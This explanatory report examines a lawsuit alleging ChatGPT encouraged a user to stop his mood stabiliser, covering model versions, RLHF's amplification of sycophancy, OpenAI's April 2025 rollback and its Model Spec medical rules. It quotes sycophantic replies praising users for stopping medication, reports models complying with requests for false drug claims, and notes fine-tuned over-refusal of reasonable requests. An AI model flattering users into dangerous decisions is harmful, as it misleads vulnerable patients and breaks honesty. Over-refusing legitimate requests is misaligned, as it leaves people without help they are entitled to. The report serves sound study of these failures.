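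GPT-4o was the default for at most 67 days of Rosenthal's use, from June to early August. If the important exchanges took place then, his case would resemble those of the plaintiffs who name GPT-4o, and evidence about how OpenAI trained and tested that model could apply directly to his case. But if he had reached his limit and the fallback model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the replies, his lawyers would need evidence about that model, which has attracted far less attention.

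GPT-5 was the default model for 97 days, from early August to mid-November. If Rosenthal received the alleged advice in this period, evidence about GPT-4o would reveal little about the answers he received, unless he paid for ChatGPT and had selected the older model. His lawyers could instead cite GPT-5's launch announcement, which listed health among the subjects in which the model had "state-of-the-art performance" and might have encouraged people to rely on its medical answers. OpenAI could cite the same claim as evidence that it had worked to improve those answers.

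An answer from August or September would have come from GPT-5 before OpenAI's October update, which gave it additional training on distress. A harmful answer from late October would be more awkward for the company, since mental health experts had guided the update. But OpenAI designed the update to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services, not to prevent mistakes about how two drugs interact.

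GPT-5.1 was the newest model for 29 days, from mid-November to early December, although paying users could still select GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The alleged advice could date from this period, since some patients relapse within weeks of stopping a mood stabiliser such as lithium, but Rosenthal would have had little time to become ill and enter hospital by 31 December.

Based on dates alone, GPT-4o and GPT-5 are both serious candidates for the model that gave the alleged advice. GPT-5 was the default for longest. Rosenthal also reportedly used ChatGPT more heavily over time and seems to have moved from poetry to medication, both of which favour later conversations. But he would have needed time to stop his medication and become ill, which favours earlier ones, and a subscription would have kept GPT-4o available to him for almost the whole period. Other lawsuits name GPT-4o, but that does not establish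 that it was responsible in this case.

If Rosenthal used ChatGPT regularly from June into the autumn, he probably received answers from at least two models. One could have suggested a drug, and another could have approved his decision to stop the mood stabiliser. His lawyers would then have to show a fault in each model they blame, or in something the models shared, such as ChatGPT's safety checks.

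### Different versions under one name

Knowing that GPT-4o wrote a reply would not identify the version, because OpenAI trains new versions of a model, called snapshots, and releases them under the existing name. OpenAI lists three GPT-4o updates in the first four months of 2025, on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April, followed by the reversal on 29 April. A user would have seen "GPT-4o" in the menu throughout.

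In the service OpenAI sells to software developers, a model name can also point to whichever snapshot is newest, as "chatgpt-4o-latest" did in 2025. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to a similar pointer, "chat-latest", on 6 August 2026. A developer who used that name before and after the update would have reached different snapshots without changing any code.

One example is from June 2025, the month Rosenthal started. On 6 June, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini that it had released less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers. Its automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags, the warnings that software attaches to potentially problematic text. Users who chose o4-mini in the first days of June may have used the faulty snapshot, but they would have seen the same model name as users who chose it a week later, after the withdrawal.

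OpenAI can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by editing its system instructions. OpenAI includes this text in each conversation to direct the model's responses, and users normally don't see it. On 12 May 2025 the company changed GPT-4o's instructions so that it would use the image generator more reliably. This was the last change to GPT-4o that OpenAI listed before GPT-5 replaced it as the default. If the list is complete, GPT-4o stayed the same during the roughly two months when it was Rosenthal's default model.

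The list may be incomplete, because OpenAI could have released small changes without adding an entry. Only its internal records would show them. When OpenAI announced an earlier GPT-4o update in August 2024, it wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the model's answers had changed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. It also said its team was constantly adjusting the model.

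OpenAI also changed GPT-5 without renaming it. Eight days after the model's release, the company made its default personality warmer, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start". The October update changed how GPT-5 Instant handled distress. GPT-5 replies from 10 August, 10 September and 10 October could therefore reflect three different versions.

Users could also change how ChatGPT answered. With GPT-5, OpenAI let them choose a personality, such as the sarcastic "Cynic" or the warm "Listener", and they could already write custom instructions. ChatGPT could also draw on earlier conversations through its memory feature. Two people using the same snapshot on the same day could therefore get very different replies to the same question about lithium. If Rosenthal had told ChatGPT to be encouraging, or to stop recommending doctors, OpenAI would raise it.

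### Records that would identify the model

The conversation history that Rosenthal can download from his account is probably the most useful record. It labels each reply with a model name, such as "gpt-4o" or "gpt-5", so it should show whether the model changed partway through a conversation. The label does not usually identify the snapshot, or specific version, of the model. Screenshots are weaker evidence because the name at the top of the screen is the model the user selected, which may not be the one that wrote a particular answer.

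Rosenthal could also have asked ChatGPT which model was active, a question OpenAI says it answers. Such a reply in his logs would help, but it would apply only to that moment in the conversation, so the stored label would be a better record.

Knowing whether Rosenthal paid for ChatGPT and when he entered hospital would help narrow down which model answered him, even without the chats. Receipts or bank statements would show whether he paid. If he did not, GPT-4o is very unlikely to have answered anything he typed after the August changeover. If he entered hospital before 7 August, GPT-5 could not have given any advice that led there. If he entered in December, GPT-5 is a stronger candidate, though earlier chats with GPT-4o could still have contributed.

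Unlike the user's file, OpenAI's server logs could show the exact snapshot, the system instructions in force and whether the router had moved a message to another model. Rosenthal's lawyers would have to request these records in discovery, and it is not publicly known how much of this detail OpenAI keeps or for how long. Some deleted conversations may survive because, from May to September 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit required OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. That period covers the first months of Rosenthal's use.

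These records matter more because nobody can now put Rosenthal's questions to the same models in ChatGPT. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT two weeks later, along with GPT-5. It removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported that Sam Nelson's family filed their suit on 12 May. OpenAI replied that the version Nelson used was no longer available, which by then would have been true of most models ChatGPT had offered in 2025.

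An expert might still be able to test an old model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it announced no change for developers, and it may have kept the snapshots it used in ChatGPT. A court could order the company to run Rosenthal's questions through the right snapshot, with his earlier messages and settings. The answers would probably differ from the originals because language models choose their words partly at random. Repeating each question many times would show how often the model endorsed stopping a mood stabiliser, which is useful evidence of a design fault, but only the original logs can show what it told Rosenthal.

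## How ChatGPT came to agree with users too readily

If ChatGPT did support Rosenthal's decision to stop his mood stabiliser, one likely reason is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. But other models show the same tendency, which comes largely from how companies train chatbots.

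### How training can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model on examples of good answers before starting reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using a combination of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

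Scores for what people like often start with comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Nobody can compare every answer a model writes during training, so developers use the choices to train a second system, the reward model, which predicts what people would have picked. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, is a widely used way of turning choices into scores:

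P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, and A's chance rises as its lead grows.

Suppose a user writes that he has felt well for months and is going to stop his mood stabiliser. Answer A congratulates him on listening to his body. Answer B warns him that relapse is common after stopping and urges him to call his doctor first. If 60 of 100 raters pick A, the formula puts A's score about 0.41 above B's (the natural logarithm of 60/40). Training on these votes teaches the reward model to score A higher, but the votes don't show whether the raters thought A was more accurate or just found it kinder.

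The chatbot then trains to score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the training pushes. With a lead of 0.41, each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of answer A by 1.5. If the model chose A 20% of the time before this stage, and B otherwise, the shares change like this:

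| Training pressure (β) | Odds of A against B | Share of replies that validate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 8 | 6.41 | 86% |

A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. In this example, which uses invented numbers, raters favour the validating answer by only 60 to 40, but the chatbot gives it 86% of the time.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 replies that accepted the user's answer and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies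 to each prompt and kept only the one with the top score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and rarer on the others, so preference training can also push a model towards the truth.

Their analysis also suggests that the choice of raters matters. The scores depend on the logarithm of the odds, so a few lopsided losses for agreeing replies can outweigh many narrow wins. If agreeing replies win nine comparisons by 60 to 40 and lose a tenth by 99 to 1, the average slightly favours correction. Psychiatrists might vote that heavily against an answer that praises someone for quitting lithium, but ordinary users, who may not know the risk, probably would not.

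Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the misconception behind the question. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button works in much this way, and votes from it contributed to what went wrong in April 2025.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including newer data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI explained that a thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users' votes can favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been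 limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. So did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their votes, preferences between answers and usage patterns. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company released the new version because of the good test results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

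The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the training, it relied on users' votes. If users prefer agreeable answers, a model trained on their votes will do well in a test that counts those votes. Such a test also ends too early to catch the harm that matters most with medication. Someone told he was right to stop a drug might like the answer, vote for it, and relapse two months later.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it had expected. It edited the system instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the explanation "relatively thin" and noted that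 OpenAI had not confirmed whether its fix included removing an instruction to match the user's "vibe".

In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had gone beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health. It said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. This account may be more useful to Rosenthal's lawyers than the faulty update itself, because it shows that OpenAI knew of the danger about a month before he started using ChatGPT.

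The episode only partly supports his lawyers' argument that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. A thumbs-up measures approval, not time spent. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) stated that the company did not aim to hold people's attention or measure success by time spent or clicks. However, OpenAI did examine usage patterns, among other results, in A/B tests, and it launched the April version partly because users who tried it liked it.

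Restoring the previous version may not have removed the problem, because warning signs had appeared before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In *AI Craziness Notes*, the blogger thezvi dates a rise in cases of this kind to the GPT-4o update of 27 March and thinks that a memory upgrade on 10 April made it worse. This argument is based on timing, and the growing number of users could explain some of the rise.

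The version OpenAI restored was presumably the March one, the last it had listed before April's, and it was probably still the default when Rosenthal started in June. It was less sycophantic than the version OpenAI withdrew, but OpenAI didn't quantify the difference in either of its accounts.

### The reply about stopping medication

The best-known reply from the days before the rollback was about psychiatric medication. CNN (2025) reported that when a user wrote, "I've stopped my meds and have undergone my own spiritual awakening journey," ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey."

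CNN did not identify the user. The BBC's Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, attributed the reply to someone who had described it on Reddit, and reported that OpenAI declined to comment. The source was probably a post on r/artificial whose title warned that someone would "end up dead". That title comes from AI Newspaper Today's *GPT-4o Safety Scare*, an anonymous article and a weak source, but YourTango's *People Are Developing Delusions & 'Psychosis' From Using ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a very similar warning from the person who posted the reply. YourTango adds that ChatGPT praised the user's "immense courage" and that the user was running an experiment to prove a point, which would mean that no patient had stopped treatment.

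A screenshot also leaves out whatever the user typed beforehand, and some Reddit commenters objected that earlier instructions could have produced the reply. That is possible, but the reply is believable because OpenAI admitted that the update made the model validate people too readily. VentureBeat quoted a second example, a test prompt from an account on X that often criticises AI, in which the user said he had stopped his medication and left his family over radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT's answer began by thanking him and included the words "good for you".

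Another chat from the Reddit thread, quoted in a Hacker News discussion that the website frontpage reproduces, went differently. The user had stopped an antipsychotic and heard what seemed to be the voice of God. ChatGPT called this a powerful moment and gently advised staying grounded. The user then asked why it had not suggested talking to a doctor. Later, when the user described a dangerous plan, ChatGPT wrote that this was psychosis and told the user to stop. GPT-4o could praise, hedge or warn, depending on the user's wording and the length of the conversation.

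In both the viral exchange and Rosenthal's account, a user had decided to leave treatment and the chatbot reportedly approved. But Rosenthal says he was a real patient and ended up in hospital, and he began using ChatGPT at least a month after the rollback. His allegations also cover doses and drug interactions, which the viral reply did not mention. The Reddit user had presented the decision as a spiritual awakening, which invited congratulation. If Rosenthal asked a plainer question, such as whether it was safe to stop, a sycophantic model would have had less to agree with.

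### Long conversations and memory

Most of the viral examples were single exchanges, whereas Rosenthal reportedly used ChatGPT for months. Length matters because ChatGPT gives the model earlier parts of the conversation, including the model's own replies, along with the latest message. A user can therefore build a case against his doctor over dozens of messages before he asks about a drug. If ChatGPT has already praised his plan, that praise is part of the text the model is continuing, so the model is less likely to change course suddenly.

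Pressure from the user may add to this. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged an answer and asked "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one.

In a post on 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI was also still looking for ways to make ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier chats. The post was about people in crisis, not questions about drugs, but the weakness could affect any safeguard that depends on training.

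Another example in the post is closer to Rosenthal's situation. Someone who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that he is invincible and can drive all day and night. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could "subtly reinforce it" by exploring the idea with curiosity. Going without sleep and feeling invincible are typical signs of mania. GPT-5 was already the default model, and OpenAI was still working on an update to fix this. No report says that Rosenthal was becoming manic that September, but if he was, this weakness, which OpenAI had described publicly only weeks earlier, could have affected ChatGPT's replies to him.

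Memory can carry a user's opinions from one conversation to another. Suppose a user complains in June that his doctor overmedicates everyone, and in August opens a new chat to ask whether he still needs his tablets. If ChatGPT has stored the complaint, the complaint can influence the answer even though he has not repeated it. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory can also protect people. If ChatGPT had stored that a user took lithium, it could warn him about ibuprofen when he asked about a headache.

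Rosenthal's reported use fits this pattern fairly well. It began with poetry, where most people welcome encouragement, and became heavier over time, so the conversations may have taken on a warm tone before medication came up. But heavy use does not always mean long conversations. He may have opened a new chat for each poem and kept memory switched off.

### False drug information on request

A model can also write something false about a drug at a user's request, even when it has the right information. In *When helpfulness backfires* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues tested this with 50 drugs, from very common to rare, that each have one brand name and one generic name. Their earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

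The researchers asked five models, three from OpenAI and two Llama models from Meta, to write a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, so the request makes no sense, like asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. The researchers then repeated the request, this time telling the models they could refuse and prompting them to recall first how the two names were related.

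| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | At least 66%, mostly without explaining the error |

Giving GPT-4o permission to refuse was enough to raise its refusals from 0% to 62%. The model had the knowledge needed to object, but by default it carried out the instruction.

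Extra training also helped. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 300 examples of illogical requests paired with good refusals. Before this training, the model refused 12 of 100 similar requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples. Afterward, it refused all 100 and gave the correct reason in 79. It also became somewhat too cautious, complying with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests.

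These figures do not show how often ChatGPT endorsed bad decisions about medication. The GPT-4o version in the study dates from May 2024, and the researchers used it through OpenAI's service for developers, without ChatGPT's memory. Writing a persuasive letter is also a normal task for a chatbot, and a patient who followed the study's letter would have taken the same drug under another name.

The study shows that a model can know about drugs and still fail to correct a user's false premise. This is relevant to the alleged error about drug interactions, because if Rosenthal asked ChatGPT why his mood stabiliser clashed with another drug, it could have produced a convincing reason even if the two did not interact.

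### How sycophantic answers affect users

Sycophancy could have harmed Rosenthal only if ChatGPT's agreement also changed what he did. The best evidence that agreement can change people's intentions comes from experiments on personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

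The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict and saw either a sycophantic reply or one that disagreed with the person asking. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who got the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. They were also 28% less willing to apologise or make amends in the first and 10% less willing in the second. The effects held after the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they were not limited to especially suggestible people.

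Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training can then reinforce sycophancy, because people reward the answers that mislead them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants in total. They found that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

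Opinion among ChatGPT users is mixed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of online discussions, found that about 9% expressed serious concern, for instance that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts. Other users valued the support and treated the chatbot as an accessible form of therapy.

The live experiment is the better guide to Rosenthal's case because its participants, like him, were discussing their own lives. Its effects were smaller and were measured after a single conversation. Months of agreement could have a larger effect, or a user could learn to discount the praise. Deciding whether to apologise after a quarrel is also very different from deciding whether to take a prescribed drug. Researchers could not ethically have a chatbot encourage patients to stop mood stabilisers, so direct experimental evidence on that decision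 is unlikely.

The most plausible link is confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, a 2026 study of chatbot feedback, cites earlier experiments in which sycophantic models made people more confident. A patient who feels sure of his decision to stop has less reason to call his doctor.

### Whether newer models are better

OpenAI reported that GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model from August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often. The Decoder reported that after further training that October, GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o and was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

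In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced short "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The work covered only those dangers, so it would not apply to a user who planned to stop taking lithium but expressed no wish to harm themselves or others.

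Sycophancy also persists in other companies' chatbots. According to figures Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found it in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The prompt that led to the viral medication reply was also partly about spirituality.

If Rosenthal received the alleged advice from GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o, sycophancy is therefore a somewhat weaker explanation, though still a possible one.

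### Telling agreement from error

Sycophancy does not explain every bad answer. Shapira and colleagues count an answer as sycophantic only when the model agrees with a false belief that the user has signalled, and they exclude mistakes that the model would make without that signal. An expert could apply the same distinction by asking a model two versions of a question many times each, one neutral ("Can I take ibuprofen with lithium?") and one that includes an opinion ("Ibuprofen is fine with lithium, isn't it?").

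| Neutral question | Question with the user's opinion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right | Usually right | No general fault on this point |
| Usually wrong | Usually wrong | Plain error |
| Usually right | Usually wrong | Sycophancy |

Rosenthal's allegations probably don't all have the same explanation. Sycophancy is a natural explanation if ChatGPT approved a decision he had already made. It explains much less if ChatGPT proposed a dose he had not mentioned, because there was no opinion for it to agree with. In that case, the model might have confused two drugs, or repeated a usual adult dose without asking about his kidneys. If he suggested the dose himself and ChatGPT approved it, the cause could be either sycophancy or an error of this kind.

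OpenAI's accounts of the April update are relevant to a claim that ChatGPT agreed too readily, but they contain little about whether its facts were right. If the claim is that ChatGPT gave a wrong dose, tests of the model's medical accuracy would be more useful to Rosenthal.

ChatGPT can support a patient's choice without being sycophantic. A fair way to check for sycophancy is to keep the medical facts the same and reverse what the user wants. For example, two men with identical histories might ask about lithium, one hoping to stop taking it and the other hoping to stay on it. ChatGPT could reasonably offer them different practical help, in a different tone, but it should give both the same account of the risk of relapse. If it describes a smaller risk to the man who wants to stop, it is adjusting the facts to suit him.

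A model that always opposed stopping medication would also give bad advice, such as urging a man who developed an unexplained rash while on lamotrigine to keep taking it.

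## OpenAI's rules for medical answers

OpenAI had written rules for answers about medication throughout the period in which Rosenthal says he used ChatGPT. The most important is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave. In the edition of 12 February 2025, a passage called "Provide information without giving regulated advice" covers legal, medical and financial questions. Under this passage, the model should give the user information but not "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should also include a short disclaimer, a suggestion to seek qualified help, or both.

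The passage includes two examples. In the first, a user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. OpenAI approves of an answer that gives a sudden drop in blood pressure as the typical cause, mentions other possible causes and explains when to see a doctor. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule, even if the diagnosis is right. In the second, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and a reply that does little more than decline also breaks the rule. OpenAI therefore wanted its models to help users without deciding for them.

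The wording allows many answers between those failures. For example, a worried reader could easily take "Many people with your history do well on lamotrigine" as a recommendation, even though it is not definitive advice.

The passage has the same wording in the 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), so it presumably applied to Rosenthal's conversations whenever they took place.

### Whether a user could override the medical rule

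Every passage in the Model Spec and every message in a conversation has a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. In February the order was platform, developer, user and guideline. By October OpenAI had split the top level into "root" rules, which nothing can override, and "system" rules, which only OpenAI can change. A developer is normally a business building its own product on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI can also act as the developer in ChatGPT.

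The passages that matter most for Rosenthal's allegations have different levels:

| Passage | Level | Could a user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive medical advice | Developer, in both editions | No |
| Support in mental health discussions | User, in both editions | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| No sycophancy | User, in February | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| No encouragement of self-harm | Platform in February, root in October | No |
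| No encouragement of delusions or mania | Root, in October | No |

Under OpenAI's written rules, a user could not switch off the medical rule. A message such as "I know you're not a doctor, just give me a number" would be a user-level instruction, and the developer-level rule should override it. The plaintiffs in the suit over Bowen Wan's death reportedly attack OpenAI on this point. If they mean that the written rules let any user cancel the medical rule, the text contradicts that claim.

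They would have a better argument about where OpenAI placed the rule. It ranks below the company's fixed safety rules, so a developer can explicitly turn it off. This is sensible because software for hospital doctors may need to give firmer answers than a consumer chatbot. But outsiders can also build customised versions of ChatGPT, known as custom GPTs, and can act as the developer in them. Neither Turkish report says that Rosenthal used one. OpenAI also promised in the October edition that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT would never override anything above the guideline level. On a natural reading, this means that a stored memory that a user distrusts his doctor should not weaken the medical rule.

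The mental health passage is stricter about medication but easier to override. It tells the model to avoid diagnoses, unrealistic reassurance and "recommending specific treatments or medication". Suppose a user writes, "I'm depressed. Skip the sympathy and tell me which antidepressant to take." The user has explicitly declined sympathy and arguably waived the ban on recommending a drug. The medical rule still applies, so the model could compare antidepressants but should not choose one for the user.

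On sycophancy, OpenAI wrote in February that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the model should act as "a firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. About ten weeks later, in April, OpenAI released an update that broke these rules.

OpenAI also instructed the model not to let lower-ranking text, including its own earlier messages, affect how it interprets a higher-ranking rule. If ChatGPT had praised Rosenthal's judgement for weeks, that praise should have made no difference when he asked about his mood stabiliser. This instruction addresses one way long conversations can go wrong, but a written rule does not guarantee that training will produce the behaviour.

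### How far the rules bound the models

OpenAI has always said that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind a new edition, can accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

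In the same article, OpenAI wrote that it usually aims the document at model behaviour zero to three months ahead. By that measure, its models should have been following the February rule on medical advice by about the middle of May, shortly before Rosenthal started using ChatGPT. This could help him, because it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that the rule was only a long-term goal. However, OpenAI was describing its usual practice, not making a promise about any one rule, and a court would treat a company's own standards as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal test.

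The company would also find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen wrong doses. Both editions list "providing incorrect medication dosages" as an example of an execution error, in which the model understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out. The suggested remedies include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

### A general question about a drug class

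A question such as "How do mood stabilisers differ from antidepressants?" is the easiest kind of request, because the user asks for information and does not mention a decision.

A compliant answer would explain what each class of drug treats and name the main risks. It should mention that an antidepressant taken alone can set off mania in someone with bipolar disorder, since leaving that out could mislead the people most likely to ask. The only disclaimer it would need is a sentence suggesting that a prescriber can say which class suits a particular person. Refusing to answer would be a failure under OpenAI's rules.

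If this is what Rosenthal's complaint means by help in choosing drugs, ChatGPT did what OpenAI wanted, but it broke the medical rule if it told him which drug to take. The rule governs how firmly the model advises and does little to make its facts correct, so an answer could have the right tone and a proper disclaimer and still contain the alleged error about drug interactions.

### A request for a personal dose

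A harder request would be, "My doctor can't see me until next month. How much lithium should I take?"

OpenAI's two worked examples concern dizziness and shares, so applying the rule to doses requires some inference. A compliant answer could state the usual starting dose on the US label and explain that doctors adjust it using blood levels, kidney function and the patient's other drugs. It should not tell this user to take the label's dose. It could suggest calling the doctor's office, a pharmacist or an urgent-care clinic before next month, and should list the signs of lithium poisoning that need emergency treatment, such as vomiting, a coarse tremor and confusion.

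It should probably also ask whether he is already taking lithium and at what dose. A guideline in the February edition advises the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and a wrong assumption about lithium can do serious harm. Asking a clarifying question does not permit the model to give a personal prescription, however. If the user supplies his weight, his kidney results and a list of his drugs, the request looks more like a medical consultation, and a firm dose based on those details would break the rule more clearly than a guess would.

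ChatGPT breaches the rules if it tells a user "Take 600 mg twice a day", or if it replies "Yes, that dose is right for you" to a figure the user suggested. A personal tapering schedule, which Law360 reports is at the centre of the Wan suit, would normally be a breach too. Reading back the dose printed on a patient's own prescription label would not be a breach.

Without the replies themselves, Rosenthal's allegation about doses could describe either a compliant answer or a plain breach of the rule.

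### An announcement that the user is leaving treatment

The third request may not contain a question at all: "I've stopped my mood stabiliser, and I feel clearer than I have in years."

Here the user has made a decision and seems pleased with it. To comply, the model could acknowledge that he feels better without approving of the reason. It would warn him that relapse is common after stopping some mood stabilisers and can come within weeks, and that stopping some of them suddenly can cause seizures. It would ask which drug he took and how he stopped. It would also urge him to tell his prescriber soon, even if he does not plan to restart, and to watch for signs of relapse, such as needing much less sleep.

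It would not simply tell him to return to his old dose, because that too would be definitive advice and can be dangerous with lamotrigine after a gap.

The honesty passage in the February edition treats deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. A warm reply that left out the risk of relapse would at least go against the purpose of that passage, whether or not a model can withhold something "deliberately".

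OpenAI's guidance on warmth could lead a model to praise a harmful decision. The mental health passage recommends reinforcing a user's positive behaviour and offers sample praise for the strength it takes to reach out for help. The viral reply from April 2025 used much the same tone to praise a user for stopping his medication, telling him "I am so proud of you". The passage also warns against normalising harmful behaviour, so the reply did not follow OpenAI's guidance. But a model can apply that warning only if it recognises that stopping a drug may be harmful.

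A user can make this harder by adding, "Don't lecture me, just be supportive." He can reasonably ask for a gentler tone and fewer opinions, since the mental health and sycophancy passages are user-level defaults. But the medical rule outranks his request, so ChatGPT still must not endorse stopping the medication.

The date of such a message also matters, because in October OpenAI extended its top-level rule on self-harm to delusions and mania. In one example, a user who has gone two nights without sleep feels close to "universal truths" and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. In the approved reply, ChatGPT notes the lack of sleep and the impulsive decision, and encourages the user to rest and talk to a professional or someone trusted. In the reply that breaks the rule, it celebrates the user's energy and finds flights. If Rosenthal showed similar signs when he announced that he had stopped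 his medication, the October edition would have required ChatGPT to respond to them. The February edition had no rule on mania, though other passages still discouraged praise.

Of Rosenthal's three main allegations, this one conflicts most directly with OpenAI's rules, if ChatGPT approved of stopping rather than just leaving the choice to him and his doctor.

### The usage policies and the terms of use

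OpenAI's *Usage Policies* set rules for the people who use its services, while the Model Spec governs what the model does. OpenAI revised the policies on 29 October 2025, two days after the new edition of the Model Spec. The revised policies prohibit using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The same list of prohibited uses also covers weapons development, threats and gambling.

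Many users took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's medical AI work, responded that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but could still help people understand medical and legal topics, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. In its change log, OpenAI said it made the revision to create one set of policies for all its products.

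That explanation is accurate but incomplete. The policies in force earlier in 2025 already banned tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the use of AI was disclosed. However, the ban was in a section for people building on OpenAI's platform, so it did not formally cover ordinary ChatGPT users. It covered everyone once OpenAI merged the lists, but the model's behaviour stayed the same.

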